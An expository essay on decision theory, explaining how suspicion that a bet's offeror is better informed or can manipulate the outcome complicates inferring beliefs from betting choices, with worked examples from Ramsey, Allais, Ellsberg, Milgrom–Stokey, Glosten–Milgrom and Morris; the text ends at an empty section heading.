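# Separating Beliefs from Utilities When Bets May Be Manipulated

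## Bets, beliefs and values in expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It represents what a person believes with one set of numbers, called probabilities, and what she values with another, called utilities. Bets are its usual examples because their terms specify what the person gains if some event happens and what she loses if it does not. Theorists have also used bets to measure beliefs, by inferring them from the bets that someone accepts or refuses.

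Some bets are a poor way to find out what a person believes. Suppose a stranger at a train station offers a woman a bet on a toss of his own coin. He will pay her $30 if it lands heads, and she will pay him $20 if it lands tails. She refuses. Perhaps she thinks this coin favours tails. Perhaps she would have called the coin fair before the offer, but now wonders why a stranger would propose such generous terms. Or perhaps she trusts both the coin and the man, but needs her last $20 for her ticket, so losing it would hurt her more than winning $30 would help. Her refusal alone doesn't show whether she doubts the event, distrusts the person offering the bet, or values the prize too little to risk the loss.

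The stranger is the *offeror* and the woman is the *agent*. She might distrust him for two reasons. He may have made the offer because he knows something about the coin that she does not (a *selected offer*), or he may be able to change how the coin lands (a *manipulated outcome*). Below, *suspicion* means that the agent gives at least one of these possibilities a positive probability.

### The formula and one bet

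A *state* is a way the relevant part of the world may turn out, here heads or tails. An *act* is an option open to the agent, such as taking the bet or walking away. An *outcome* is what she ends up with, given her act and the state. Her *probability* for a state is a number between 0 and 1 that measures her confidence in it, and her probabilities over all the states sum to 1. Her *utility* for an outcome is a number that measures how much she values it. Subjective expected utility ranks each act by multiplying, state by state, the probability of the state by the utility of the outcome there, and adding up:

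SEU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

The word "subjective" means that the probabilities are the agent's own. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived an expected-utility rule for gambles with stated chances. Leonard Savage extended the rule to gambles without stated chances in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) (Mongin, 2018, *The Allais Paradox*). He showed that anyone whose preferences among acts meet certain conditions chooses as if she had a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

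If the agent's probability for heads is ½ and each dollar is worth one unit of utility to her, with 0 for walking away, the coin bet has an expected utility of ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5, and she should accept. Each of the three reasons for refusing makes the expected utility negative. If she thinks the coin lands heads only one time in three, it is ⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 20, or about −3.3. If she thinks the coin is fair but gives a probability of ⅓ to the offeror being able to make it land tails at will, her probability for heads is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, and the expected utility is again about −3.3. If she trusts him entirely but gaining $30 is worth only 15 units to her while losing $20 lowers her utility by 20, it is ½ × 15 − ½ × 20 = −2.5.

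So the theory can justify her refusal on any of the three grounds. But the formula uses one number, the probability of heads, to represent both doubt about the event and distrust of whoever offers the bet. An observer who sees only the refusal can tell only that the whole sum was below zero.

### Fair odds and the Dutch book theorem

A single refusal is a crude measurement, so the classical proposal is to vary the terms until the agent has no preference. Consider a ticket with price C that pays a prize S if some proposition A is true and nothing otherwise. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) count the bet as fair for an agent if she is willing to take either side of it, buying or selling the ticket. If C/S is the same for all her fair bets on A, that ratio is her *betting rate* for A. Her *fair odds* are the odds at which she is indifferent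 between betting on A, betting against it and not betting. For example, someone who is indifferent between buying and selling a $40 ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow has a betting rate of 0.4 for rain, or odds of three to two against.

Buying the ticket gains her S − C if A is true and loses her C if it is false. If her probability for A is p and her utility is proportional to money, the expected utility of buying is p(S − C) − (1 − p)C = pS − C, which is zero exactly when C/S = p. This derivation assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not A is true, which does not hold if her utility is state-dependent. It also assumes that being offered the ticket does not change p.

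Nothing so far requires the agent's betting rates to obey the rules of probability. The Dutch book theorem gives a reason why they should. If her fair odds break those rules, there is a set of bets, each of which she regards as fair, that together guarantee her a loss however things turn out. Such a set is called a Dutch book. The most important of the rules here is additivity, by which the probability that one or the other of two propositions is true equals the sum of their probabilities if they cannot both be true.

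The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the payoffs when betting rates break that rule. For example, in a race with several runners, an agent might have a betting rate of 0.3 for Anna winning, 0.3 for Bella winning, and only 0.5 for either of them winning. A bettor sells her a $100 ticket on Anna for $30 and a $100 ticket on Bella for $30, then buys a $100 ticket on "Anna or Bella" from her for $50. She has paid $60 and received $50. If Anna or Bella wins, she collects $100 on one ticket and owes $100 on the one she sold. If another runner wins, no ticket pays. She loses $10 in every case. If her rate for "Anna or Bella" had been above 0.6, the bettor would have made the same trades in the opposite direction.

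If an agent's betting rates obey the rules of probability, no finite collection of bets at those rates can lose money in every state. Each bet has an expected value of zero under the agent's probabilities, so the collection does too, but a collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value.

The Dutch book argument makes strong assumptions about its agent. In Armendt's version, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the agent announces her betting rates and commits herself to bets at those rates for stakes of any size. The bettor she faces is cunning and knows her rates, but has no information about the world that she lacks. The agent must also regard a bundle of fair bets as fair. That assumption is safe enough if her utility is proportional to money, but much less so if losing the first bet would leave her unable to bear losing the second.

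For a suspicious bet, the assumption about information matters most, because it rules out the man at the station. An agent who faces someone better informed has good reason not to post a single rate at which she will take either side of a bet. She might buy a $100 ticket on rain for at most $30 and sell one for no less than $50, and that gap alone does not expose her to a sure loss. Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, argues that the proponents of subjective expected utility always understood that rational people would leave such a gap when the other side may hold private information. The Dutch book theorem is therefore mathematically sound for rates posted under protected conditions, but it gives no reason to accept a stranger's bet at those rates.

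### Ramsey's worry

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey was the first to work out how to derive probabilities from choices. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, he endorsed the old practice of measuring a person's belief by proposing bets, but warned that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter his state of opinion". He compared this to measuring electric intensity by introducing a charge and observing the force on it, where the new charge can disturb the distribution being measured.

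Ramsey's own method does not assume that utility is proportional to money, so it can deal with the traveller who needs her last $20. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that he began with a proposition whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake and which she thinks exactly as likely as not. Gambles on that proposition put her values for outcomes on a numerical scale. If she is then indifferent between an outcome of value b for certain and a gamble that gives her value a if R is true and value c if it is false, her degree of belief in R is (b − c)/(a − c). With a = 10, b = 4 and c = 0, it is 0.4. The method still requires someone to offer her the gambles.

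Others worried about who takes the other side of the bet. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in a passage that Morris quotes alongside Ramsey's, noted that people who bet against an individual may have better information than he has, or may already know the result. Émile Borel had made the point earlier about poker, where an opponent's large bet changes one's estimate of his hand, and so changes the very judgement the bet is about. Morris also quotes a textbook example in which someone tells a room full of meteorologists that the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.95, and they all rush to bet with him. Most people in that position would want to reconsider their estimate.

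Rabinowicz and Eriksson generalize the worry into an objection to identifying beliefs with betting rates. Whether an agent would accept a bet on A depends on how confident in A she would be if she were in a position to make it, and this can differ from how confident she is now. This can happen even without an opponent. For example, a man who is fairly sure that he will sleep tonight may lie awake if he has money on it. They consider a reply from Richard Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb that the belief relevant to behaviour is the one the agent holds after the offer, and that in the simple cases her betting rate does match that belief. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the purpose of proposing the bet was to learn what she believed beforehand.

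Both sides have a point, and which one matters depends on the purpose. When the woman at the station decides whether to take the bet, she should use the probability she holds after hearing the stranger speak. A psychologist who wants to know what she believed about the coin before anyone spoke cannot simply infer it from her answer.

### The Allais bets

Up to here the agent's choices, however hard to interpret, have all fitted the formula. Two famous sets of choices appear not to fit it under any interpretation. The French economist Maurice Allais put forward the first in 1952 and 1953. His prizes were 100 and 500 million francs; the modern version usually has 1 and 5 million dollars. A lottery with a hundred numbered tickets makes the structure visible:

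| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A gives 1 million for sure. B gives a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. C gives an 11% chance of 1 million, and D gives a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people choose A over B because they see no reason to risk a certain fortune. They also choose D over C because 10% and 11% feel similar and 5 million is much more than 1 million.

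Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B requires

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1). The two results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Great caution about money cannot rescue the pair, because any degree of caution is already in the numbers u(0), u(1) and u(5).

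The table shows where the conflict comes from. A and B have the same entry for tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The *independence axiom* is one of the conditions from which theorists derive expected utility. Under this axiom, if two gambles share a component, replacing that component with another in both should not reverse the preference between them, so the shared entries should not affect either choice. Mongin adds that attributing the violation to independence requires a further premise, that the agent treats a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles as equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. The contradiction with expected utility as a whole does not depend on that premise.

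Allais intended the bets as an argument about how the "rational man", as opposed to the "real man", would choose. Mongin shows this from the record of a 1952 conference in Paris, where Allais faced Savage and Paul Samuelson. Allais argued that very prudent people who understood probability would choose A and D, and he saw nothing irrational in those choices. Decision theorists later came to treat the bets as an experiment that refutes expected utility as a description of how people behave. The label "paradox" came into systematic use only in 1979 and, on Mongin's account, is little more than a convenient name for a conflict with received opinion, which favoured expected utility.

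### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais bets everyone knows the chances, and what cannot be found is a utility function. The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices for which it is the probabilities that go missing. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets on its colour:

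| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People typically prefer red to black when offered the first two bets, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" when offered the last two. Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have confirmed this pattern.

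There are only two prizes, so all that matters about utility is that $100 is better than nothing. Preferring red to black then requires p(red) > p(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), hence p(black) > p(red). No assignment of probabilities satisfies both. Pessimism about black does not resolve the conflict, because an agent who thinks black balls are scarce must think yellow ones are plentiful, and she should then value "red or yellow" highly.

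The two popular bets both have a known chance of winning, ⅓ for red and ⅔ for "black or yellow". The chance on black could be anything from 0 to ⅔, and on "red or yellow" anything from ⅓ to 1. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known chances over unknown ones that no single assignment of probabilities can represent. Ellsberg thought the preference was deliberate and orderly, and held that one cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. Machina and Siniscalchi call the choices paradoxical because they contradict the hypothesis that the agent has subjective probabilities at all. This makes the urn a deeper problem than the Allais bets for anyone who hopes to infer beliefs from bets.

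Both contradictions depend on the assumption that the agent accepts the description she hears. Grant, Kline and colleagues (2016), in *A theory of robust experiments for choice under uncertainty*, state explicitly for the urn that the only states are the three colours and that the colour of the ball does not depend on which bet she picks. The statistician Joseph Kadane proposed in 1992 that healthy scepticism, a suspicion that the experimenter may rig things against the subject, could explain both sets of choices within expected utility.

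### Three things that "linear" can mean

Arguments about suspicious bets often depend on whether utility is "linear", a word with three separate meanings. Utility is *linear in money* when each extra dollar adds the same amount, so that $200 is worth exactly twice $100. The calculation of fair odds above relied on this. An agent with this kind of utility cares only about average winnings. In the Allais bets, she chooses B, which averages $1.39 million, over A, which averages $1 million. She also chooses D, which averages $500,000, over C, which averages $110,000, so her choices don't produce the paradox.

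Utility is *linear in lives* when saving two million people is worth exactly twice as much as saving one million. The same definition applies to worlds when the good at stake is the number of worlds that go well. Utility can be linear in lives without being linear in money. A person's second car may mean far less to her than her first, even if she values the thousandth life saved as much as the first. But if she will give all her winnings to a cause that saves lives at a constant cost per life, her utility is linear in money too. Linearity in lives is demanding. If the dollars in options A and B are replaced with people rescued, the agent must give up a certain million rescues for a gamble with a 1% chance of rescuing nobody, because the gamble averages 1.39 million.

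*Weighted linear utility* is a technical name for something else, a generalisation of expected utility which makes no claim that two of anything are worth twice as much as one. Here "linear" concerns probabilities. Ordinary expected utility is linear in them: an even chance of two gambles has a value halfway between theirs. In the weighted version each outcome x also carries a weight w(x), which multiplies its probability, and a division then rescales the results to sum to one:

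V = Σ p(x) w(x) u(x) ÷ Σ p(x) w(x)

If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula reduces to expected utility. If they differ, outcomes with large weights count for more than their probabilities alone would justify. In the example of the coin at the station, each side has a probability of ½ and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. If the loss has twice the weight of the gain, the rescaled figures are ⅓ for the win and ⅔ for the loss, and the bet is worth about −3.3. This is exactly the value it had for the agent who thought the coin was fair but saw a one-in-three chance that the stranger controlled it.

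## When the offer itself is evidence against the bet

The stranger at the station hadn't tossed his coin yet, so the woman had to consider both what he knew and whether he could influence the toss. If a bet is on something that has already happened, she only needs to consider what the person offering it knows. Suppose a colleague offers to sell her a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the home team won last night's match. She hasn't heard the result, and she thinks the home team had a 60% chance of winning.

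Before he spoke, she would have valued such a ticket at $60. But he may have seen the score, and if he has, he would offer to sell the ticket only if the home team had lost. She therefore needs the probability that the home team won given that he made this offer. That probability can be below one half even though she has learned nothing new about either team.

### How much suspicion justifies a refusal

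Let p be her probability for the event before the offer, and r the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Let q be her probability, also before the offer, that the offeror knows the result and will offer the ticket only when the event is false. An offeror who doesn't know the result always offers the ticket. Assume also that whether he knows the result is independent of what it is, and that her utility is linear in money for stakes of this size.

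If the event is true, only an uninformed offeror will make the offer, so it has a probability of 1 − q. If the event is false, the offer is certain. By Bayes' theorem, her probability for the event after the offer is

p(event given the offer) = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq).

Accepting is right when this is at least r. Multiplying out gives p − r ≥ pq(1 − r), and hence

q ≤ (p − r) ÷ [p(1 − r)].

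With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the limit on q is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or ⅓. Out of 150 mornings like this one, the home team would have won on 90. On 50 of the mornings the colleague knows the score, so he keeps quiet after the 30 wins and offers the ticket after the 20 defeats. On the other 100 he offers it regardless, after 60 wins and 40 defeats. She hears 120 offers, and 60 of those tickets pay, so on average a ticket is worth the $50 he charges. If q were ½, it would be worth about $43, and refusing would maximise her expected utility.

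The q in this rule is her probability, before he offers the bet, that he knows the score. It is easy to confuse with her probability after the offer, which is lower because an informed colleague would have kept quiet after a win. In the example, only 20 of the 120 offers come from a colleague who knows. So if she estimates the chance that he knows after hearing the offer, she should refuse when it is more than one in six.

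The offeror's information may also be unreliable. Suppose the most he can have is a tip that is right 80% of the time, whichever team won, and that if he has a tip, he offers the ticket only when the tip points to a home defeat. The limit on q then rises from ⅓ to ½. If the tip is right only 60% of the time, she loses nothing on average by accepting, even if she is certain that he has a tip.

The Monty Hall puzzle, based on a television game show, is a well-known case of a possibly selected offer. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show that the car isn't there and lets her switch to the remaining door. If he always does this, switching wins two times in three. If he does it only when her first choice was right, switching always loses. The formula covers the cases in between, with p = ⅔ and r = ½, since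 staying wins whenever switching loses. The limit is again ½, so she should switch unless she thinks the host is more likely than not to be playing the trick. In a 1991 interview quoted in *The Monty Hall Controversy*, Hall agreed that contestants should switch but warned, "if he has the choice whether to allow a switch or not, beware."

### When accepting becomes reasonable again

The same calculation is simpler in odds. The agent's odds on the event after the offer equal her odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the offer if the event is true divided by its probability if the event is false. In the match example this ratio is 1 − q. Anything that moves it closer to 1 makes accepting more reasonable, however much the offeror knows.

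Suppose the colleague names a price of $50 and lets her choose whether to buy the ticket from him or sell it to him. If he would do this whatever the score was, his offer is no evidence about the match, so her probability stays at 0.6 and she should buy. Morris makes the same point about a version of Ellsberg's urn, where someone who can choose from the whole menu of bets can infer nothing from the menu about what the other person knows. But letting her choose no longer protects her if the colleague knows that she favours the home team. He can then expect her to buy, and offer the choice only when the home team has lost. She could defend herself by tossing a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, but her expected gain would then be zero whatever he knows, so she would have no reason to bet.

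The model also assumed that an uninformed colleague always offers the ticket, but he may have no reason to. If he shares her estimate and only wants to make money, he won't sell for $50 a ticket he thinks is worth $60. Then only an informed seller would make the offer, so her probability for a home win should drop to zero when she receives it. To accept, she needs to believe that he has some other reason to sell.

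One such reason is insurance. Suppose an ice-cream seller earns $100 on a dry Saturday and nothing on a wet one, and everyone thinks the chance of a dry Saturday is 60%. He sells a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if Saturday is dry. He will now have $50 whatever the weather, instead of an average of $60 with a risk of getting nothing. He gives up $10 on average for this security, and the buyer gains $10 on average. He might still have seen a better forecast than she has, but insurance is enough to explain his generous price, so she can reasonably give q a low value.

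An offeror might also be paid a flat fee to offer everyone in a room the same ticket at the same price. He makes the offer whether the event is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and she should buy at any price below her own p. She should still find out who set the price, because the seller's ignorance doesn't protect her if his employer chose the price after learning the result.

### When both sides may know something

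In many bets each party has some private information, and each has to ask why the other is willing. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information trade and common knowledge*, give an example in which two people consider an even bet of one dollar. One of five signals has occurred, and the two agree on the probability of every combination of signal and result:

| Signal | Agent wins | Offeror wins |
|---|---|---|
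| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The agent can tell only whether the signal is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and the offeror can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose it is 3. The agent knows that it is 3 or 4, so her chance of winning is 0.20 out of 0.30, or ⅔. The offeror knows that it is 2 or 3, and his chance of winning is also ⅔. If each considers only their own evidence, they bet.

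They also bet if each thinks one step further. The agent sees that the offeror would like his side of the bet whether the signal were 3 or 4, so she concludes that she learns nothing from his willingness. But the case for betting disappears if they keep reasoning. At signal 1 the offeror would know that he wins only one time in five, and would refuse. So an agent who knows that the signal is 1 or 2, and who finds him willing, should infer that it is 2 and refuse, because her chance there is only ¼. Likewise, the offeror should refuse if he knows that the signal is 4 or 5, because the agent would refuse at 5. An agent who knows that the signal is 3 or 4 can then infer from his willingness that it is 3, since he would refuse at 4. The chances at 3 are even, so she has nothing to gain and will refuse if she is at all risk-averse.

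Milgrom and Stokey's general result, the no-trade theorem, concerns traders who receive private information after making every mutually beneficial trade that their earlier beliefs and needs allowed. None of them is risk-seeking. They agree on how likely each signal is in each state, although they may disagree about how likely the states are. It is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, meaning that each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under these conditions, every trader is indifferent between making the trade and not making it. If they are all strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place.

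The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some circumstances it was common knowledge that everyone accepted the new trade and that at least one trader strictly gained from it. The traders could then have agreed beforehand to make the trade in exactly those circumstances. Before any information arrived, that agreement would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, but the proof assumes that no such opportunities remained. The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982), in *Don't Bet on It*, similarly conclude that if two people start from the same probabilities and know what kind of evidence the other has, merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

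These results depend on strong assumptions about the people involved. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (Uneasy Money, 2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so avoids explaining how information gets into prices. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos, 2021) extends the theory to people who make mistakes in processing information. It finds that several conditions are especially important for speculation, including that people never rule out what is actually true and that they know what they know. The woman with the colleague can justify refusing without these assumptions, because her limit on q depends only on her own probabilities and the price. The theorem doesn't apply to the ice-cream seller, because he still had a useful trade to make.

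### Dealers who expect to meet insiders

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, explain how a stock dealer can stay in business when some traders know more than he does. He posts an *ask* price, at which he will sell one share, and a lower *bid* price, at which he will buy one. Customers arrive one at a time. Some are insiders, and others trade for their own reasons, such as a sudden need for cash. The dealer can't tell them apart. Although he makes the offer, he is the one who has to be suspicious, because the customer decides whether to buy, sell or leave.

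In the model, the dealer is risk-neutral and has no costs, and competition keeps his expected profit on each trade at zero. So he sets the ask at the expected value of the share given that the next customer buys, and the bid at its expected value given that the next customer sells. The woman conditioned on her colleague's offer in the same way, but the dealer does it in advance for both possible replies.

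In one of their examples, the share is worth either $1 or $11, insiders know which, and everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell at any price. Suppose the two values are equally likely, so without insiders the dealer would buy and sell at $6. If a fraction α of customers are insiders, the next customer buys with probability (1 + α)/2 when the share is worth $11, and with probability (1 − α)/2 when it is worth $1. A purchase raises the probability of the high value from ½ to (1 + α)/2. This makes the ask 6 + 5α dollars, and by the same reasoning the bid is 6 − 5α. With 10% insiders the prices are $6.50 and $5.50, and with 20% they are $7 and $5. The dealer covers the losses to insiders with gains from everyone else.

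This works only while enough uninformed customers remain. In another version of the example, these customers buy less as the price rises. If 30% of customers are then insiders and the high value has a prior probability of 0.2, the dealer can't break even at any ask price, because each increase drives away more of the people whose purchases would have covered his losses. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a market that closes like this tends to stay closed, because without trades nobody learns what the insiders know. They allow only one share per trade. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price Trade Size and Information in Securities Markets*, let the quantity vary, so the size of an order also changes beliefs about the share's value.

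### Reluctance to bet on either side

Many people won't bet either way on an event whose chances they don't know, except on very good terms. Morris set out to explain this reluctance without giving up subjective expected utility. In his model, two people start with different probabilities for an event, and each then receives a private signal. Someone else sets the ticket price, so it is not evidence of anything. The bet goes ahead only if both accept.

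In his worked example, each signal is a number between 0 and 1, and high numbers are more likely if the event is true. Suppose a woman starts with a probability of 0.9, her opponent starts with 0.5, and she receives a signal of ½, which favours neither side. If she ignored her opponent's willingness to bet, she would pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event is true. But at a price of 75 cents, he will sell only if his own signal is ½ or lower, which is three times as likely if the event is false. Her odds that the event is true therefore fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should pay at most 75 cents. She also shouldn't sell him a ticket for less than a dollar, because he started out more doubtful than she did and would buy only on strong evidence that the event is true.

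These two will bet at some price only if, before seeing a signal, one of them gives the event more than four times the odds the other does. If his starting probability is 0.5, hers must be above 0.8 for her to bet on the event, or below 0.2 for her to bet against it. When both start with the same probability, they never bet, which agrees with the no-trade theorem.

The pattern in Morris's explanation, where someone buys below one price, sells above another and does nothing in between, requires signals that vary smoothly. If there are only a few possible signals, the pattern can break down, and a better price can be a good reason to refuse. In another of his examples, the woman's starting probability is ⅚ and her opponent's is ½, and each receives a good or bad signal that is right two times in three. With a bad signal, she buys the ticket at 70 cents but refuses it at 60. At 70 cents he will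 sell whatever his signal is. At 60 cents he will sell only if his signal is bad too, and two bad signals lower her probability to 5/9, or about 0.56. She starts buying again at 55 cents.

Morris also argues more broadly that someone who doesn't know the true probability of an event must lack some relevant information, and that whoever she bets against would profit from having it. She only has to think her opponent might know more than she does to explain her hesitation. He accepts that this doesn't fully explain such hesitation, because many people still avoid unknown chances when they can choose either side of a bet. He suggests that they are misapplying a sensible rule of thumb, which is to distrust anyone who asks for odds at which they would bet either way. This would explain their choices without justifying them.

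### Can suspicion excuse any refusal?

If q can take any value, the theory seems to allow every refusal, because a q close enough to 1 makes the ticket a bad buy however high p is and however low the price. Morris concedes that appealing to hidden information may look almost tautological. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, discuss a related defence, the redefinition strategy, in which theorists redescribe a choice so that it no longer conflicts with expected utility. Both defences face the worry that a theory compatible with any choice doesn't explain why people choose as they do.

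Morris reports a different objection from the economist Truman Bewley. Bewley doubted that people refuse bets out of mutual suspicion, because they usually seem "very fond of their own decisions". His doubt about how people behave is reasonable, but it does not affect whether a suspicious person is right to refuse.

The charge of tautology can be answered because q is a claim about the offeror that the agent should be able to defend. In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (1992), Kadane insists that expected utility uses the decision maker's own beliefs, including any probability she gives to the offeror behaving strategically. But she can have better or worse grounds for those beliefs. The relevant evidence includes whether the colleague could have seen the score, how often he proposes bets and wins them, and whether he has another reason to sell at this price. A q of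 0.9 would be hard to defend if he had spent the night on a plane without a phone signal.

Her q also commits her to certain answers if the terms change. With p = 0.6, these are the values that q must exceed to justify refusing a ticket that pays $100:

| Price of the ticket | Refusal is right if q is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | 0.33 |
| $40 | 0.56 |
| $30 | 0.71 |
| $10 | 0.93 |

If she refuses at $50 because she thinks q is 0.4, she should buy at $40. This is a fair test only if someone else sets the new price, because she may become more suspicious if the offeror cuts it himself. A small q also justifies only a small gap between her buying and selling prices. If q is 0.1 whichever side he offers, she should pay up to about $57 for the ticket and sell him one for anything above $62.50.

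A stricter test is to offer her two tickets and let her choose one. One pays $100 if the home team won, the other pays $100 if it didn't, and each costs $45. Whatever she thinks the offer reveals, her probabilities for the two results must add up to 1, so she must value at least one of the tickets at $50 or more. No value of q can justify refusing both, unless the offeror can still change the result after she has chosen. Morris suggests a similar test for a series of choices. If hidden information can explain each of someone's refusals only by supposing that the other party knows something different each time, he would conclude that the person has a real aversion to unknown chances.

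Market data can be used to check for suspicion without asking anyone what they believe. A dealer may set his ask price above his bid because he fears insiders or because he needs to cover his costs. Glosten and Milgrom show that these two reasons affect later prices differently. If he is only covering costs, the recorded price tends to bounce between the ask and the bid, so a rise is more likely to be followed by a fall. If he fears insiders, each purchase raises his estimate of the share's value, and the price has no tendency to fall back. The more the gap is due to fear of insiders, the closer the correlation between successive price changes should be to zero.

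## Offerors who react to or predict the choice

When the colleague let the woman choose between two tickets on last night's match, her suspicion of him was no reason to refuse both, because the result was already settled. Suppose instead that the match is next Saturday and he will referee it. He offers her a $50 ticket that pays $100 if the home team wins. If she buys it, he can disallow a home goal, so the chance of a home win depends on whether she buys the ticket.

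### Probabilities that depend on the act

Savage's formula gives each state one probability and uses it for every act. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who says that Savage's framework makes sense only if the probabilities of the states are independent of what the agent chooses. The referee breaks this assumption. The woman thinks the home team has a 60% chance of winning if she doesn't bet. If she uses that figure for both acts, the ticket is worth $60 and she should buy it, however likely the referee is to cheat.

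The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the restriction. As *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains, he added to the usual table of values a second table, which gives the probability of each state for each act. The general formula is

EU(act) = Σ p(state given the act) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

and a probability that varies with the act in this way is an *act-dependent probability*.

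Savage's formula still works if the agent describes the states differently. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, defines a state as a complete list of what would happen under each available act. The referee's possible reaction then becomes part of the state. If the woman thinks there is a one-in-four chance that he would overturn a home win after selling her the ticket, her table looks like this:

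| State | Probability | If she refuses | If she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home team wins whether or not she bets | 0.45 | $0 | gains $50 |
| Home team wins only if she doesn't bet | 0.15 | $0 | loses $50 |
| Home team doesn't win either way | 0.40 | $0 | loses $50 |

These probabilities are the same for both acts. Buying has an expected value of 0.45 × 50 − 0.55 × 50 = −$5, so she should refuse. Karni's method also produces a fourth state, in which the home team wins only if she bets. She can give this state a probability of zero if she is sure the referee won't help her.

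The new states are harder to observe than the old ones. If she buys the ticket and the home team doesn't win, she may never learn whether the referee made the difference. Karni compares this to a patient who has an operation at one hospital and can't find out how it would have gone at another. Although the new states help her decide, they leave a problem for a psychologist who wants to infer her beliefs from her choices. Savage's derivation needs her preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states, including some that contradict the states. One has her buy the ticket and collect on a home win in the state where buying it prevents a home win. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper discusses three ways of dealing with such incoherent acts and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

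### The referee's chance to cheat

Let m be her probability that the referee will turn a home win into some other result once she has bought the ticket. If p is the chance of a home win without interference, her chance of winning the bet is p(1 − m). At a price of r for a ticket that pays 1, she should buy when p(1 − m) is at least r, which means

m ≤ 1 − r/p.

With p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the limit is ⅙. Above that she should refuse.

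This limit is half the ⅓ that applied to a colleague who might already know the score. An informed seller who keeps quiet after a home win costs her a $50 profit. A referee who overturns a home win costs her that profit and her $50 stake, so 10 overturned wins in 100 matches cost her as much as 20 withheld offers.

Choosing her side doesn't protect her either. Suppose he offers two $45 tickets, one paying $100 if the home team wins and the other paying $100 if it doesn't, and he is equally willing to interfere against either. The first is worth 60(1 − m) dollars to her and the second 40(1 − m). These values add up to less than $100 because he acts after seeing which ticket she holds. She should refuse both if m is above ¼. Tossing a coin to pick a ticket wouldn't help, since he would still see the ticket before interfering.

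Baccelli analyses the opposite case, in which the bettor can influence the event. In one of his examples, a manager can recommend for or against the promotion of a colleague's employee, and can thereby set its probability anywhere from ¼ to ¾. If her utility is linear in money, a $100 ticket on the promotion is worth $75 to her, and so is a $100 ticket against it, because she would use her influence to make whichever bet she held as likely as possible to win. If a hostile offeror had this influence instead, each ticket would be worth only $25 to her, because the offeror would make her bet as unlikely as possible to win. In both cases, the price she would pay does not show how likely she thinks the promotion is if nobody interferes.

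The woman has better defences than choosing a side. She could insist on a different referee, or keep her choice of ticket secret until the match is over. If she keeps it secret, he can still interfere, but he has to guess which result would hurt her.

### When the offeror has already guessed

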